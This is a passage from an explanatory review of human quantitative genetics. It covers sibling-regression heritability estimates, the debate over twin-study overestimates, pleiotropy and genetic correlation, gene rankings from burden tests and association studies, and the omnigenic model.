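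The largest sibling regression so far is *Within-family heritability estimates for behavioural and disease phenotypes from 500,000 sibling pairs*, which Loïc Yengo, Peter Visscher and colleagues released in 2025 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They analysed 14 traits in about 500,000 pairs of siblings of diverse ancestries, using data from the genetic testing company 23andMe. Their heritability estimates were 0.34 ± 0.05 for having taken up smoking, 0.18 ± 0.04 for alcohol consumption, 0.27 ± 0.11 for number of children, 0.48 ± 0.13 for a question about whether people prefer to talk or to listen, and 0.43 ± 0.06 for type 2 diabetes. Estimates were similar across ancestry groups. The environments that siblings share also contributed to behaviour, and Yengo and colleagues think this may have inflated estimates based on comparisons between families.

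In *Yengo et al on within-pair heritability*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer (2026) criticises the choice of traits. He points out that number of children and physical activity did not reach the paper's threshold for significance. (This suggests that the ± figures are standard errors, since 0.27 ± 0.11 would then miss a threshold corrected for 14 traits.) He also objects to using a single question about talking and listening as a measure of personality. Without that question, smoking was the only behavioural trait with an estimate that was both significant and above 0.2.

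The talking and listening result is also odd because Turkheimer gives the correlation between siblings as only 0.11. With a heritability of 0.48, additive effects alone should produce a correlation of 0.24, so if both figures are on the same scale, c² would have to be about −0.13. Perhaps talkative children turn their siblings into listeners, or interactions make the slope steeper. The heritability estimate may also be too high, as its standard error allows.

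The study left out education and cognitive ability, the traits at the centre of the argument, citing "ethical restrictions". The evidence on them comes from much smaller samples. Gusev cites a study by Markel and colleagues of about 80,000 pairs, which estimated the heritability of educational attainment at 7.6% with a standard error of 9.5 points, so values from zero to about 26% are compatible with the result. Another sibling regression, in Mexico City, gave −10% with a standard error of 11 points.

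*Within-family effect of ancestry on complex traits in a Mexican population* cautions that the Mexican result could be a sampling error and that assortative mating could have hidden some of the genetic variance. Assortative mating makes siblings more alike genetically whether they share 46% or 54% of their DNA, so sibling regression counts its contribution as c². In the earlier example of a trait with a true heritability of 0.40, sibling regression would give 0.32, just as the twin design does. The results for education are therefore weak evidence that its direct heritability is near zero, but fairly good evidence that it is below the roughly 40% that comparisons of relatives suggest.

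### The dispute over twin estimates

In 2025 Gusev argued that these results had mostly answered the question of missing heritability. In his analysis, estimates from RDR in Iceland, sibling regression at 23andMe and whole genomes in the UK Biobank each averaged about 30%. Comparisons of relatives in the same data gave 41% or 42%. Published twin estimates for the same traits averaged between 50% and 60%. He concluded that twin studies overestimate additive heritability roughly twofold.

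The sibling data are the best evidence for this. Sibling regression already includes the effects of undiscovered rare variants, so they can't explain why it gives lower figures than twin studies. It also includes interactions, so if these made the twin estimates high, they should have raised the sibling estimates too. Assortative mating lowers both equally. If the figures were otherwise comparable, the obvious remaining explanation would be that identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins. Gusev adds that the three methods rest on very different assumptions, and that it would be a strange coincidence for them to agree if all were wrong.

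Other commentators drew the opposite conclusion from the whole-genome study. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate*, also on Astral Codex Ten, gives the case made by the writers Emil Kirkegaard and Cremieux. Sceptics had long asked why nobody could find the genes if traits were so heritable, and the study found 88% of the heritability it was looking for. It was designed to measure this proportion, and there are reasons to think it underestimated the heritabilities themselves. The UK Biobank's reasoning test is short, with a reliability of only about 0.61. About 39% of the variance in scores is therefore error, which genes cannot explain. Dividing the heritability estimate of about 33% by 0.61 gives about 55%, within the range of twin studies. Healthy people are also more likely to volunteer, which may reduce the variation in the sample. Adoption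 studies support this side too. They do not assume that identical and fraternal twins have equally similar environments, and *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability* maintains that they give similar figures to twin studies.

The correction for reliability is legitimate, but it magnifies any stratification and indirect effects remaining in the 33% by the same factor. White blood cell counts and other biological measurements were also less heritable in the UK Biobank than in twin studies, which is a harder problem for Gusev. On average, the estimates from relatives were about 60% as high as the twin estimates, with no clear difference between behavioural and biological traits. If parents treating identical twins alike were the whole explanation, the gap should be larger for schooling than for blood cells. Neither stratification nor assortative mating inflates twin estimates, although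 Astral Codex Ten's summary of the case against twin studies blames both. Stratification raises the correlations for identical and fraternal twins equally, and assortative mating lowers the estimate.

The two sides mostly rely on different comparisons. The 88% compares two figures from one population and one set of measurements, but it can't show how much of either is a direct effect. Sibling regression and RDR are much better at isolating direct effects, but Gusev had to compare their estimates with twin estimates from other samples. The agreement on 30% is weaker than it looks, since the three averages cover mostly different traits and the whole-genome average isn't restricted to direct effects. We can also infer little about education from an average of height, eye colour, asthma and smoking. A decisive study would apply all these methods, including the twin design, to the same traits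 in the same population, and nobody has done this on a large enough scale.

BMI is one of the few traits that researchers have studied with all the methods, though in different samples. According to Gusev, heritability estimates for BMI are 29% to 34% from RDR and whole genomes, 47% to 55% from comparisons of relatives, 39% to 55% from sibling regression, and 65% to 75% from twin studies. The sibling estimates are higher than those from RDR, which is what interactions would produce, and Gusev accepts that interactions may matter for BMI. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* suggests that non-additive genetic effects may be a very significant part of the variance in BMI, but finds that additive effects account for almost all of the twin heritability of height. If non-additive effects are that large for BMI, the twin figure would be a poor estimate of additive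 heritability, but not mostly because of the environment. Twin studies have probably overestimated the additive heritability of many behavioural traits, but a twofold overestimate has not been established for any particular one.

### The gloomy prospect and the three gaps

In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer largely accepts Gusev's reading of the evidence but doubts that heritability has a true value. Heritability differs between populations, so asking for the heritability of intelligence in general makes as little sense as asking for the variance of income without naming a country and a year. Turkheimer has never expected the heritability of any behaviour to be zero, but he is pessimistic about explaining differences in behaviour. He uses the term "gloomy prospect" for the possibility that their causes are real but so numerous, small and dependent on circumstances that research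 will never assemble them into a systematic account.

Lucas Matthews and Turkheimer divide the missing heritability problem into three gaps. The numerical gap is the difference between heritability estimates from twin studies and those from DNA. The prediction gap is the difference between how well polygenic scores predict a trait and how well one could predict it from the traits of close relatives. The mechanism gap is the lack of knowledge about how genetic differences produce differences in behaviour.

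Even if every method gave a heritability of 0.30 for IQ in the same population, a polygenic score would still depend on estimates of individual effects. By the formula used earlier for the accuracy of scores, if 60,000 independent SNPs accounted for the whole 0.30, a score based on 100,000 people would explain 10% of the variance and one based on a million people would explain 25%. Turkheimer says that a properly controlled score for IQ now explains 5% "on a good day", whereas the parents' IQs explain about half of the variance in their children's. The figure for parents requires a parent-child correlation of about 0.7, which is high. It also includes whatever parents contribute through the environment, so it is not a fair target for a score based on DNA alone, but the difference is still large. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. Among people with the same score on a predictor that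 explains 5% of the variance, the standard deviation would be 14.6 points, and even a perfect score that explained the full 30% would reduce it only to 12.5.

Better prediction would not explain how alleles affect a trait either. In an example that goes back to the sociologist Christopher Jencks, a society refuses to educate red-haired children. Siblings who inherited alleles for red hair would then get less schooling than siblings who did not. Every method in this section that isolates direct effects would correctly count this as a direct effect, because it begins with the child's own DNA. A score that included these alleles would predict schooling well until the society changed its rules, but researchers could not tell from the numbers that the effect depended on prejudice and not on anything in the brain.

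Turkheimer thinks almost nothing is known about how genes affect human behaviour. He had a bet with the political scientist Charles Murray, who expected researchers to largely understand IQ differences by 2025. Turkheimer thought this required much more than a reasonable estimate of heritability. He writes that someone with different genes would probably have a different IQ, but almost nobody can say how a specific set of genes would change it, because the answer depends on countless circumstances that researchers cannot control.

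## Pleiotropy: variants and genes that affect many traits

In Jencks's example, alleles for red hair also shorten people's schooling. This is a form of pleiotropy, a word that the German geneticist Ludwig Plate introduced in 1910, according to *Implications of pleiotropy*. Gratten and Visscher (2016) point out in *Genetic pleiotropy in complex traits and diseases* that breeders have long known from experience that selecting plants or animals for one trait changes other traits too. In humans, association studies have linked many variants to more than one trait, but this does not always mean that the variant affects them all.

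### Three explanations for a shared association

In horizontal pleiotropy, a variant affects two traits by separate routes. For example, an allele that changes a regulatory protein might alter both bone growth and the production of red blood cells. In vertical pleiotropy, the variant affects one trait, which in turn affects the other. An allele that makes people smoke more is likely to raise their risk of lung cancer, and in Jencks's example, the alleles shorten schooling only through hair colour. It is also possible that no variant affects both traits, but that two nearby variants each affect one, and linkage disequilibrium makes each variant a marker for the other.

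To rule out neighbouring variants, researchers compare the patterns of association across the region. Suppose that variant X affects only height, variant Y affects only asthma, and the correlation between the variants is r = 0.8. Each has an average z of 10 for the trait it affects. The neighbour's average z is r times as large, so height has a z of 10 at X and 8 at Y, and asthma has 8 at X and 10 at Y. All four are well above the significance threshold of 5.45, so someone who looked at only one variant would conclude that it affected both traits. But the association with height peaks at X, and the association with asthma peaks at Y. Colocalisation methods calculate how well a single shared variant would explain the two patterns, compared with two separate ones. Researchers can also put X and Y in the same regression, in which X should lose its association with asthma and Y its association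 with height. Neither approach works at r = 0.99, because the average z-scores for each trait at X and Y then differ by only 0.1, less than the typical random variation in that difference (about 0.14).

Mendelian randomisation tests whether one trait causes another. If an allele raises LDL cholesterol by a, and each unit of LDL cholesterol raises the log odds of heart disease by b, the allele should raise the log odds by a × b. Dividing its effect on heart disease by its effect on LDL cholesterol gives b, which should be the same for every variant that affects LDL cholesterol. A variant with a separate effect on heart disease will give a different ratio. Researchers can also test the opposite direction. Variants that raise the risk of heart disease through blood pressure should have no effect on LDL cholesterol. If they do, heart disease might be changing cholesterol levels.

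The method is less reliable when horizontal pleiotropy is common. If many variants affect both traits through a third process, such as inflammation, their ratios can agree even though neither trait causes the other. *Statistical methods to detect pleiotropy in human complex traits* (Hackinger and Zeggini, 2017) describes many tools for studying several traits together, each with its own limitations.

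### How much of the genome affects several traits

In 2019 geneticists in the Netherlands published a comparison of 4,155 genome-wide association studies. For the 558 traits with the most informative studies, the associated loci covered more than half of the genome, and 90% of these loci overlapped with loci for multiple traits.

This does not mean that 90% of the relevant variants are pleiotropic. A locus often contains several genes, which may affect different traits. Databases such as the UK Biobank also record traits that are nearly the same, such as standing height and sitting height. And when thousands of variants affect each trait, unrelated traits will share some by chance. In one of the simulations of schizophrenia described earlier, 6.25% of 74,062 SNPs affected the disease. Two unrelated diseases with that many relevant SNPs would have about 289 in common (74,062 × 0.0625²).

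*HOPS* scored 767,057 individual variants for horizontal pleiotropy. High scores were far more common than they would be without pleiotropy. Most of this excess came from variants whose effects were too weak to reach genome-wide significance, so counting only significant associations misses much of the pleiotropy in the genome.

Geneticists disagree about how wide a range of traits a variant can affect. According to *Large-Scale Analyses of GWAS Identify Five Key Pleiotropic Genes*, early studies suggested that variants might affect a very wide range of traits, whereas recent work suggests that most loci affect a limited group of related ones. If this second view, called modular pleiotropy, is right, a drug that acts on such a locus would have fewer side effects.

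### Genetic correlation

Genetic correlation measures whether the alleles that raise one trait also tend to raise another. If the variants are independent, it is:

r_g = Σⱼ vⱼaⱼbⱼ/√(Σⱼ vⱼaⱼ² × Σⱼ vⱼbⱼ²)

Here aⱼ and bⱼ are the effects of variant j on the two traits, and vⱼ is 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), the variance of its number of copies.

Suppose four equally common variants each add 1 mm to height. If each also adds one unit to another trait, the genetic correlation is 1. If three add a unit and one subtracts one, it is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5. If two add and two subtract, it is zero, although all four variants affect both traits. A genetic correlation of zero therefore does not rule out pleiotropy. A high genetic correlation implies that many effects are shared, or that linked variants make them look shared.

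Geneticists can estimate the correlation from relatives, by asking whether one sibling's height predicts the other's BMI, for instance. A newer method, linkage disequilibrium score regression, needs only the published results of two association studies. It multiplies each SNP's z-score for one trait by its z-score for the other. The product should on average be:

average z₁z₂ = (√(N₁N₂) × C/M) × ℓⱼ + constant

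where N₁ and N₂ are the sample sizes, C is the genetic covariance of the traits, M is the number of SNPs, and ℓⱼ is the sum of SNP j's squared correlations with the SNPs around it. A SNP with many correlated neighbours stands in for more variants, so its product should be larger if the traits share genetic effects. People who took part in both studies raise the products at all SNPs about equally, which changes the constant and not the slope. Dividing C by the square root of the product of the two genetic variances gives the genetic correlation.

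Like SNP heritability, the result is a total for the whole genome that does not depend on finding any particular variant. It also doesn't distinguish horizontal from vertical pleiotropy.

### Shared genetics of psychiatric disorders

Psychiatric disorders overlap a great deal genetically. *Isolating transdiagnostic effects reveals specific genetic profiles in psychiatric disorders* reports an average genetic correlation of 0.29 among 11 of them. Pairwise correlations ranged from −0.11 (obsessive-compulsive disorder and ADHD) to 0.90 (anxiety and major depression).

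Misdiagnosis could contribute to these correlations. If two equally common disorders had unrelated genetic causes, but 10% of the people with each diagnosis really had the other disorder, each study would measure a mixture of effects, 90% from one disorder and 10% from the other. The genetic correlation would then be 2 × 0.9 × 0.1/(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.22. This is not far below the average of 0.29, but misdiagnosis would have to be very common to produce a correlation of 0.90. The correlations may also be higher because one disorder leads to another, or because of assortative mating between people with different disorders.

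The largest study so far is *Mapping the genetic landscape across 14 psychiatric disorders* (2025), by Grotzinger, Werme and colleagues, which included 1,056,201 cases, mostly of European ancestry. They looked for factors, unobserved variables that would account for the correlations between disorders. Five factors explained, on average, about 66% of each disorder's genetic variance from common variants. One factor mainly covered schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and another covered major depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. Within each of these two groups, they found very few loci that affected only one disorder.

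The study of 14 disorders linked 238 loci to the factors. An earlier analysis of eight disorders had found 109 shared loci, 11 of which raised the risk of one disorder while lowering the risk of another, according to *Translating Molecular Psychiatry*. The genetic effects common to all 14 disorders involved very general processes, such as the regulation of gene activity. Effects specific to one factor were easier to link to particular cell types. Those shared by schizophrenia and bipolar disorder were concentrated in genes active in excitatory neurons, while the factor for depression and anxiety was associated with oligodendrocytes, the cells that insulate nerve fibres. These results support a biological connection between disorders that psychiatrists diagnose separately, but a factor is a statistical summary of many loci.

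Effects in opposite directions can also hide pleiotropy between psychiatric disorders and other traits. Schizophrenia has a genetic correlation of only about −0.2 with cognitive performance. *Collective genomic segments with differential pleiotropic patterns between cognitive dimensions and psychopathology* suggests that opposing effects in different regions of the genome may partly cancel out. Local genetic correlations, calculated for one region at a time, can reveal these opposing effects. *The genetic architecture of cortical similarity networks* paired measures of brain structure with psychiatric and other medical traits. Only 32% of the pairs had a significant genetic correlation across the whole genome, but 86% had one in at least one region, and many of the local correlations had opposite signs.

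### Two ways of ranking genes

If most relevant genes affect several traits, researchers need a way to decide which genes matter most for the trait they are studying. They often choose the genes with the strongest statistical evidence. In *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies*, Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2025) tested this practice by comparing two kinds of study for 209 traits in the UK Biobank.

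The first kind was the ordinary genome-wide association study, with about 360,000 people. The second was the burden test, which pools the rare variants that stop a given gene from making a working protein. Each person's score is the number of damaged copies they carry (0, 1 or 2), and a regression tests whether this score is associated with the trait. With about 18,500 genes to test, the significance threshold is 0.05/18,500, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. Because the variants lie in the gene itself, a burden test usually identifies the gene directly.

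Across the traits, burden tests found 1,852 significant gene-trait associations. In about 75% of these, the gene lay in a locus found by the association study of the same trait. But the loci were large. Height had 382, with a median length of 3.2 million base pairs, so they covered roughly 40% of the genome if the average length was close to the median. Finding a gene inside one is therefore only weak evidence that the two methods agree.

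Spence and colleagues therefore compared equal numbers of top results. For height, for example, burden tests had found 82 genes, so the researchers went down the list of loci from the strongest until they had chosen 82 genes. Whenever a locus contained significant burden genes, they chose those, which made the overlap as large as possible. Even so, only 480 of the 1,852 burden results (26%) were in the top loci for their trait.

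The burden tests and the association study ranked some genes very differently for height. NPR2 had the second-strongest result in the burden tests, and damaging mutations in it cause short stature in humans and mice, but its locus ranked 243rd in the association study. The locus containing HHIP ranked third in the association study, with p-values as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁵, but the burden tests found practically no evidence for HHIP or any other gene in the locus. HHIP is still a plausible gene for height, because it has a role in bone formation and interacts with proteins that guide limb growth.

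### Importance and specificity

Spence and colleagues define two properties that a researcher might want a ranking to reflect. A gene's trait importance is the square of the effect that disabling it has on the trait. Its trait specificity is that importance as a share of the gene's importance for all traits that affect survival and reproduction:

importance = γ₁²

specificity = γ₁²/Σₜ γₜ²

Here γ₁ is the gene's effect on the trait under study, and γₜ is its effect on each trait t, in units that reflect how strongly natural selection acts on that trait. The same definitions apply to a single variant, using the variant's effects instead of the gene's.

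For example, suppose a "bone gene" works almost only in growing bone, while a "regulator gene" controls other genes throughout the body. Disabling one copy of the bone gene changes height by 0.5 units and one other trait by 0.1 units. Disabling one copy of the regulator gene changes height and nine other traits by 1 unit each.

| | Bone gene | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Importance for height | 0.25 | 1 |
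| Total importance for all traits | 0.26 | 10 |
| Specificity for height | 96% | 10% |

The regulator is four times as important for height, but the bone gene is closer to what people usually mean by a "height gene".

### Why selection favours specific genes in burden tests

The strength of the evidence in a burden test depends on the effect of a damaged copy and on how many people have one. If p is the combined frequency of damaged copies, then on average:

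z² is proportional to γ₁² × p(1 − p)

Mutation and natural selection determine p, the frequency of damaged copies of the gene. In each generation, new mutations add damaged copies at a rate μL, where L is the number of positions at which a mutation would disable the gene and μ is the mutation rate at each position. Selection removes a share s of the existing damaged copies, so p settles at about μL/s, where gains equal losses.

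The next step is to work out s from the gene's effects. Spence and colleagues assume stabilising selection, in which people do best with intermediate values of a trait, and the cost of a departure grows with its square. Consider someone who is x units from the best value. An allele with effect γ moves that person to x + γ, which changes the squared distance by 2xγ + γ². Other people with the allele are on the opposite side of the best value, so the term 2xγ averages out to zero and leaves an average cost of γ². Adding this up over all traits gives s ≈ Σₜ γₜ² in the chosen units. Since p is very small, 1 − p is close to one, and so:

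z² is proportional to γ₁² × μL/s ≈ μL × γ₁²/Σₜ γₜ²

The last fraction is the gene's specificity. The gene's overall importance cancels out. If one gene has twice the effect of another on every trait, each carrier provides four times as much evidence, but selection makes carriers four times as rare.

In the example, selection acts about 38 times as strongly on the regulator as on the bone gene, so people with a damaged copy of the regulator are about 38 times as rare. If the genes are equally long and the bone gene has a z of 7, the regulator has a z of only 2.3. It needs 4.7 for significance, so it goes undetected even though it is four times as important as the bone gene.

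This reasoning applies only where selection is strong enough to determine how common the variants are. Genes with very small effects remain hard to find, so any gene a burden test detects has at least some importance. Among genes with larger effects, though, a stronger result does not indicate a more important gene.

Several results in the UK Biobank support the argument. Damaged copies are rarer in genes under stronger selection, but this is partly circular because estimates of selection rely on how rare such copies are. Stronger evidence is that genes under stronger selection had larger effects across 27 genetically uncorrelated traits. The correlation for individual genes was only 0.078, but estimates of single effects are very noisy. Among the quarter of genes under the strongest selection, the strength of a gene's burden results was not significantly related to its importance.

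Specificity is harder to check because nobody knows a gene's effects on all traits. Spence and colleagues used an imperfect substitute, which was how concentrated a gene's activity is in the tissue most relevant to the trait, such as bone for height. For nine traits they could match to one tissue or cell type, the genes whose activity was most specific to that tissue or cell type had the strongest burden results.

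The formula also contains L, which does not depend on the trait. A gene twice as long has about twice as many places where a mutation could disable it, so its z² is about twice as large. Longer genes did have stronger associations, and with more traits, without having noticeably larger effects, so they look more pleiotropic than they are.

### Variants that affect one trait through a pleiotropic gene

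By the same reasoning, association studies favour specific variants instead of specific genes, because they test variants individually. A variant can be specific even if its gene affects many traits. Suppose a variant outside the protein-coding sequence changes the regulator's activity only in growing bone. It might alter height slightly and nothing else, so selection would hardly oppose it and it could become common. An association study could then find the regulator, even though people with a disabled copy would be too rare for a burden test. NYU Langone Health's *Study Clarifies How Genetic Findings Should Be Used to Understand Disease* describes this as a way for regulatory variants to escape removal by evolution.

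HHIP may be a case of this kind, which would explain why common variants near it have such strong associations while burden tests detect none. The contrast alone does not prove this, because any gene with too few carriers would show the same contrast. The general pattern has better support. For all nine traits, variants in DNA that is accessible in only a few tissues, including the relevant one, contributed more heritability than variants in DNA that is accessible everywhere. The two kinds of study still gave different results when Spence and colleagues limited the association studies to lower-frequency variants, so variant frequency is not the main reason for the difference.

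Chance also affects how variants rank. Allele frequencies drift at random between generations, because some people have more children than others for reasons unrelated to the allele. Of two variants with the same effect, one may drift to a frequency of 30% and the other to 1%. The common one then explains about 21 times as much variance and ranks far higher. A burden test averages out much of this randomness by pooling many variants, but an association study does not. In simulations with variants of large effect, Spence and colleagues found almost no relationship between a variant's importance and the variance it explained.

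They had more success estimating a gene's importance by adding up the heritability of all the variants that act through it. If a gene strongly affects height, even variants that change its activity slightly will matter, so more variants contribute to the total. This total matched the strength of selection on genes, their stand-in for importance, more closely than burden results did.

### When strong associations look more pleiotropic

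Earlier studies found that the variants most strongly associated with one trait are also unusually likely to be associated with others, which seems to contradict the claim that association studies favour specific variants. Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues (2024) reconcile the two in an earlier version of *Specificity, length, and luck*. A variant can have a strong association because it is specific, which makes associations with other traits less likely, or because it is common, which makes its effects on any trait easier to detect.

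Suppose that two variants each change height by 0.03 standard deviations per copy and bone density by 0.015. One has a frequency of 30% and the other 5%. In a study of 360,000 people, the average z-scores are:

| Frequency | z for height | z for bone density |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| 5% | 5.5 | 2.8 |

The common variant will probably be significant for both traits. The rarer one has about an even chance of reaching significance for height and almost none for bone density. A researcher who counts significant associations will conclude that the common variant is more pleiotropic, even though the two variants have identical effects.

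Spence and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They sorted the significant variants for 18 traits into four groups by p-value. The strongest group had higher allele frequencies and more associations with other traits. Their simulations reproduced both results, even though the strongest variants in the simulations were, on average, the most specific. They could not check specificity directly in the real data, but the simulations show that counting associations is a poor way to measure pleiotropy, because the count depends on the size of the study and the frequency of the allele as well as on what the variant does.

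### What remains of "a gene for" a trait

Someone who calls NPR2 "a gene for height" may mean that disabling it changes height a great deal, or that disabling it changes little else. The first can be true without the second, because a pleiotropic gene can be essential to growth and equally essential to the heart and the blood. Ranking genes by p-value does not show which meaning applies, since p-values also depend on the length of the gene or the chance history of an allele.

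The better meaning depends on the purpose. Spence and colleagues suggest that specific genes may make better drug targets because interfering with them should cause fewer side effects. This might explain why evidence from burden tests predicts drug trial success better than evidence from association studies. For a researcher who wants to know how bodies grow, a regulator with a large effect on height is highly relevant even if it also affects nine other traits. It could also be a good drug target if a drug could change its activity in only one tissue.

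Specificity also depends on how people divide up traits. Damage to the cystic fibrosis gene impairs both the airways and the sweat ducts. The gene is highly specific if cystic fibrosis counts as one trait, but pleiotropic if lung function and the saltiness of sweat count as two. The problem is greater for a polygenic trait such as height, because thousands of loci contribute and many of them also affect traits that nobody would group with height. Whether they do so because genes regulate one another in networks, a strong claim of the omnigenic model, is a separate question.

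## The omnigenic model and its critics, since 2017

In June 2017 the geneticists Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed an explanation for why so many genes affect a typical trait, including many with no obvious connection to it. They argued that the genes active in a cell influence one another so much that a change in almost any of them slightly disturbs the few that affect the trait directly. They called this the omnigenic model. Quanta Magazine reports that the paper was immediately controversial, although many people cautiously agreed with it. Later studies have supported the claim that genetic effects are very widespread, but the claim that these effects all pass through a limited set of genes is much harder to test.

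### Height in 2017

Boyle and colleagues began with a study of height that had found 697 significant loci, which together explained 16% of the variance. To find out how many of the remaining SNPs also mattered, they treated SNPs as a mixture of two groups, one with no effect and one with effects of various sizes, and calculated how large each group must be to produce the observed results. They estimated that 62% of all common SNPs were associated with height.

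Because of linkage disequilibrium, most of these SNPs probably don't affect height themselves. SNPs with more correlated neighbours were more likely to be associated with height, and from this trend Boyle and colleagues estimated that about 3.8% of SNPs have effects of their own. This estimate is compatible with the much higher percentage of SNPs associated with height. If a SNP's association reflects 25 variants, including itself, and each has a 3.8% chance of affecting height, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.962²⁵, or 62%.

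They checked the result in an independent sample. For each SNP, they noted which allele the first study had associated with greater height, then measured that allele's effect in the second sample. If a SNP has no effect, the first study's choice of allele is random, so the second estimates should average zero. The average was above zero for most SNPs, even those with p-values as high as 0.5 in the first study. The median effect of 0.14 mm, given earlier, comes from this comparison. Starting from a smaller family-based study gave similar results, so differences in ancestry are an unlikely explanation.

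From this evidence, Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height independently. A different method had given 93,000 in 2009, and Naret and colleagues (2024) report a later estimate of 80,000, along with 4,000 to 12,000 for three molecular traits. If 100,000 variants explain 70% of the variance in height, each explains 0.0007% on average. A variant that explains this much and has a frequency of 30% would change height by about 0.27 mm per copy, and a study would need about 5.7 million people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 12,111 SNPs found in 5.4 million people are compatible with a total this large, because one significant SNP can represent several neighbouring variants and many variants must have effects below the average.

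These totals are estimates that depend on what the method assumes about very small effects, because no study can distinguish a variant with no effect from one that adds a thousandth of a millimetre. The conclusion that the effects are widespread depends much less on those assumptions. Another group had estimated that between 71% and 100% of the genome's million-base-pair segments contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia.

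### Weak concentration in relevant genes

Widespread effects would be easier to understand if most of them involved genes with a known role in the trait. Boyle and colleagues looked for this pattern in schizophrenia and two autoimmune diseases, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis.

They first compared stretches of DNA by which tissues use them. A cell reads only part of its DNA, and this part, called active chromatin, differs between tissues. Variants in DNA that is inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing to heritability. Variants in DNA that is active in most tissues contributed about as much, on average, as variants in DNA active only in the relevant one. The difference was significant only for rheumatoid arthritis. For schizophrenia, then, whether brain cells use the DNA containing a variant matters much more than whether other cells use it too.

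The pattern for genes was similar. Individual SNPs near genes especially active in the brain contributed more to schizophrenia than SNPs near genes active everywhere. But many more genes are active everywhere, so the SNPs near them contributed more in total.

Boyle and colleagues also grouped genes by function. Immune-response genes contributed more than their share to the autoimmune diseases, and ion-channel genes contributed more than theirs to schizophrenia, but the excess was modest. A category's contribution depended mainly on its size. For all three diseases, the largest category, genes whose products bind to other proteins, contributed the most.

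Studies of rare variants in schizophrenia repeatedly implicated genes that act at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Association studies of common variants had found 108 loci, some of which contained synaptic genes, but no functional category was statistically overrepresented. Boyle and colleagues inferred that rare damaging variants point to genes with a more direct role in the disease.

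### Core genes and peripheral genes

The omnigenic model explains these observations by dividing genes into two groups. Core genes affect the trait directly. Peripheral genes are active in the same cells but affect the trait only by influencing core genes. Boyle and colleagues suggested that any two genes are connected by a few steps, as members of many other networks are. A variant that changes the activity of one gene would then slightly change the activity of many others, including core genes.

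Peripheral genes can account for most of the heritability because there are so many of them. Boyle and colleagues thought they might outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more. Suppose there are 100 core genes and 10,000 peripheral ones, and that variants near each core gene contribute one unit of variance, while those near each peripheral gene contribute a twentieth of a unit. The peripheral genes then contribute 500 units and the core genes 100, so the peripheral genes account for 83% of the total.

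The model also predicts widespread pleiotropy. If two diseases involve the same kind of cell, a variant that disturbs the cell's network will tend to affect both, even if neither disease causes the other. When the two diseases have unrelated core genes, variants should affect them in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions, so the genetic correlation should be near zero. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects in complex trait evolution* points out that real networks consist partly of separate modules, which should confine many effects to particular pathways.

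Boyle and colleagues left the definition of a core gene open in 2017, and Liu, Li and Pritchard made it strict in 2019. Under the 2019 definition, a gene is core if and only if its product affects the processes behind the trait directly, without first regulating another gene. All other genes active in the relevant cells are peripheral. Someone who knew the sequence and activity of every core gene in a person could therefore learn nothing more about the trait from the peripheral genes.

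LDL cholesterol is one of the clearest examples. Its core genes include APOB, which encodes the main protein of LDL particles, and LDLR, which encodes the receptor that removes the particles from the blood. The product of PCSK9 breaks down these receptors, which makes PCSK9 an important drug target. Because it acts by regulating LDLR's product, it is peripheral by the strict definition, although Liu and colleagues admit that it is tempting to call it core. Whether a gene is core or peripheral therefore does not show how useful it would be in medicine.

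For cholesterol too, little of the heritability may lie near known core genes. Seven of the ten genes in which mutations cause inherited disorders of LDL cholesterol are in loci that association studies have found independently. But the 57 loci known at the time together explained only about 20% of the heritability, while all the variants captured by the studies explained about 80%.

Core genes are harder to single out for other traits. Liu and colleagues suspect that schizophrenia has a very large number of them, none with a large effect by itself. Educational attainment depends on many aspects of behaviour and health, each of which presumably has its own core genes. A variant's effect on educational attainment would then be a weighted average of its effects on these simpler traits.

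### Dividing the variance

Liu and colleagues also turned the model into equations. Geneticists call the amount of RNA or protein that a cell makes from a gene the gene's expression. Suppose that a trait depends on the expression of M core genes, and that each affects it in a straight line:

yᵢ = ȳ + Σⱼ γⱼ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the trait of person i and ȳ its average, xᵢⱼ is the expression of core gene j in that person and x̄ⱼ its average, γⱼ is the effect of one extra unit of expression, and eᵢ covers everything else. Peripheral genes do not appear, because they affect the trait only by changing xᵢⱼ.

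The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms, so:

variance of y = Σⱼ γⱼ²Var(xⱼ) + 2Σ γⱼγₖCov(xⱼ, xₖ) + Var(e)

where the second sum runs over all pairs of core genes. Expression itself varies partly for genetic reasons. A variant near a gene that changes its expression has a cis effect, and a variant elsewhere in the genome that does so has a trans effect. Variants in different places are roughly independent, so the genetic variance of gene j's expression is a cis part Cⱼ plus a trans part Tⱼ.

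Two core genes that lie far apart have no nearby variants in common. If a variant affects both, it must act in trans on at least one of them. The genetic covariance between two such genes, Kⱼₖ, therefore comes entirely from trans effects. Putting these parts into the formula and leaving out the non-genetic terms gives:

genetic variance of y = Σⱼ γⱼ²Cⱼ + Σⱼ γⱼ²Tⱼ + 2Σ γⱼγₖKⱼₖ

The first sum is the contribution of variants close to core genes. The other two come from trans effects, so mostly from variants near peripheral genes. The first two sums have M terms each, but the third has M(M − 1)/2 pairs. With hundreds of core genes, even very small covariances can add up to more than the first two sums combined.

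### The evidence for trans effects

Liu and colleagues estimated that trans effects account for about 70% of the heritability of gene expression. They based this on studies of several species and tissues, including two analyses of their own.

| Material | Sample | Share due to trans effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cell lines from people of mixed African and European ancestry | 89 | 88% |
| Fat and blood from families | 638 and 687 | 76% and 63% |
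| Fat, cell lines and skin from twins | 856 | 64% to 70% |
| Blood, mainly from twins | 2,752 | 69% and 77%, by two methods |
| Yeast | 1,012 | 72% |
| Mouse liver, RNA | 192 | 62% |
| Mouse liver, proteins | 192 | 72% |
| Proteins in human blood plasma | 3,301 | 78% |

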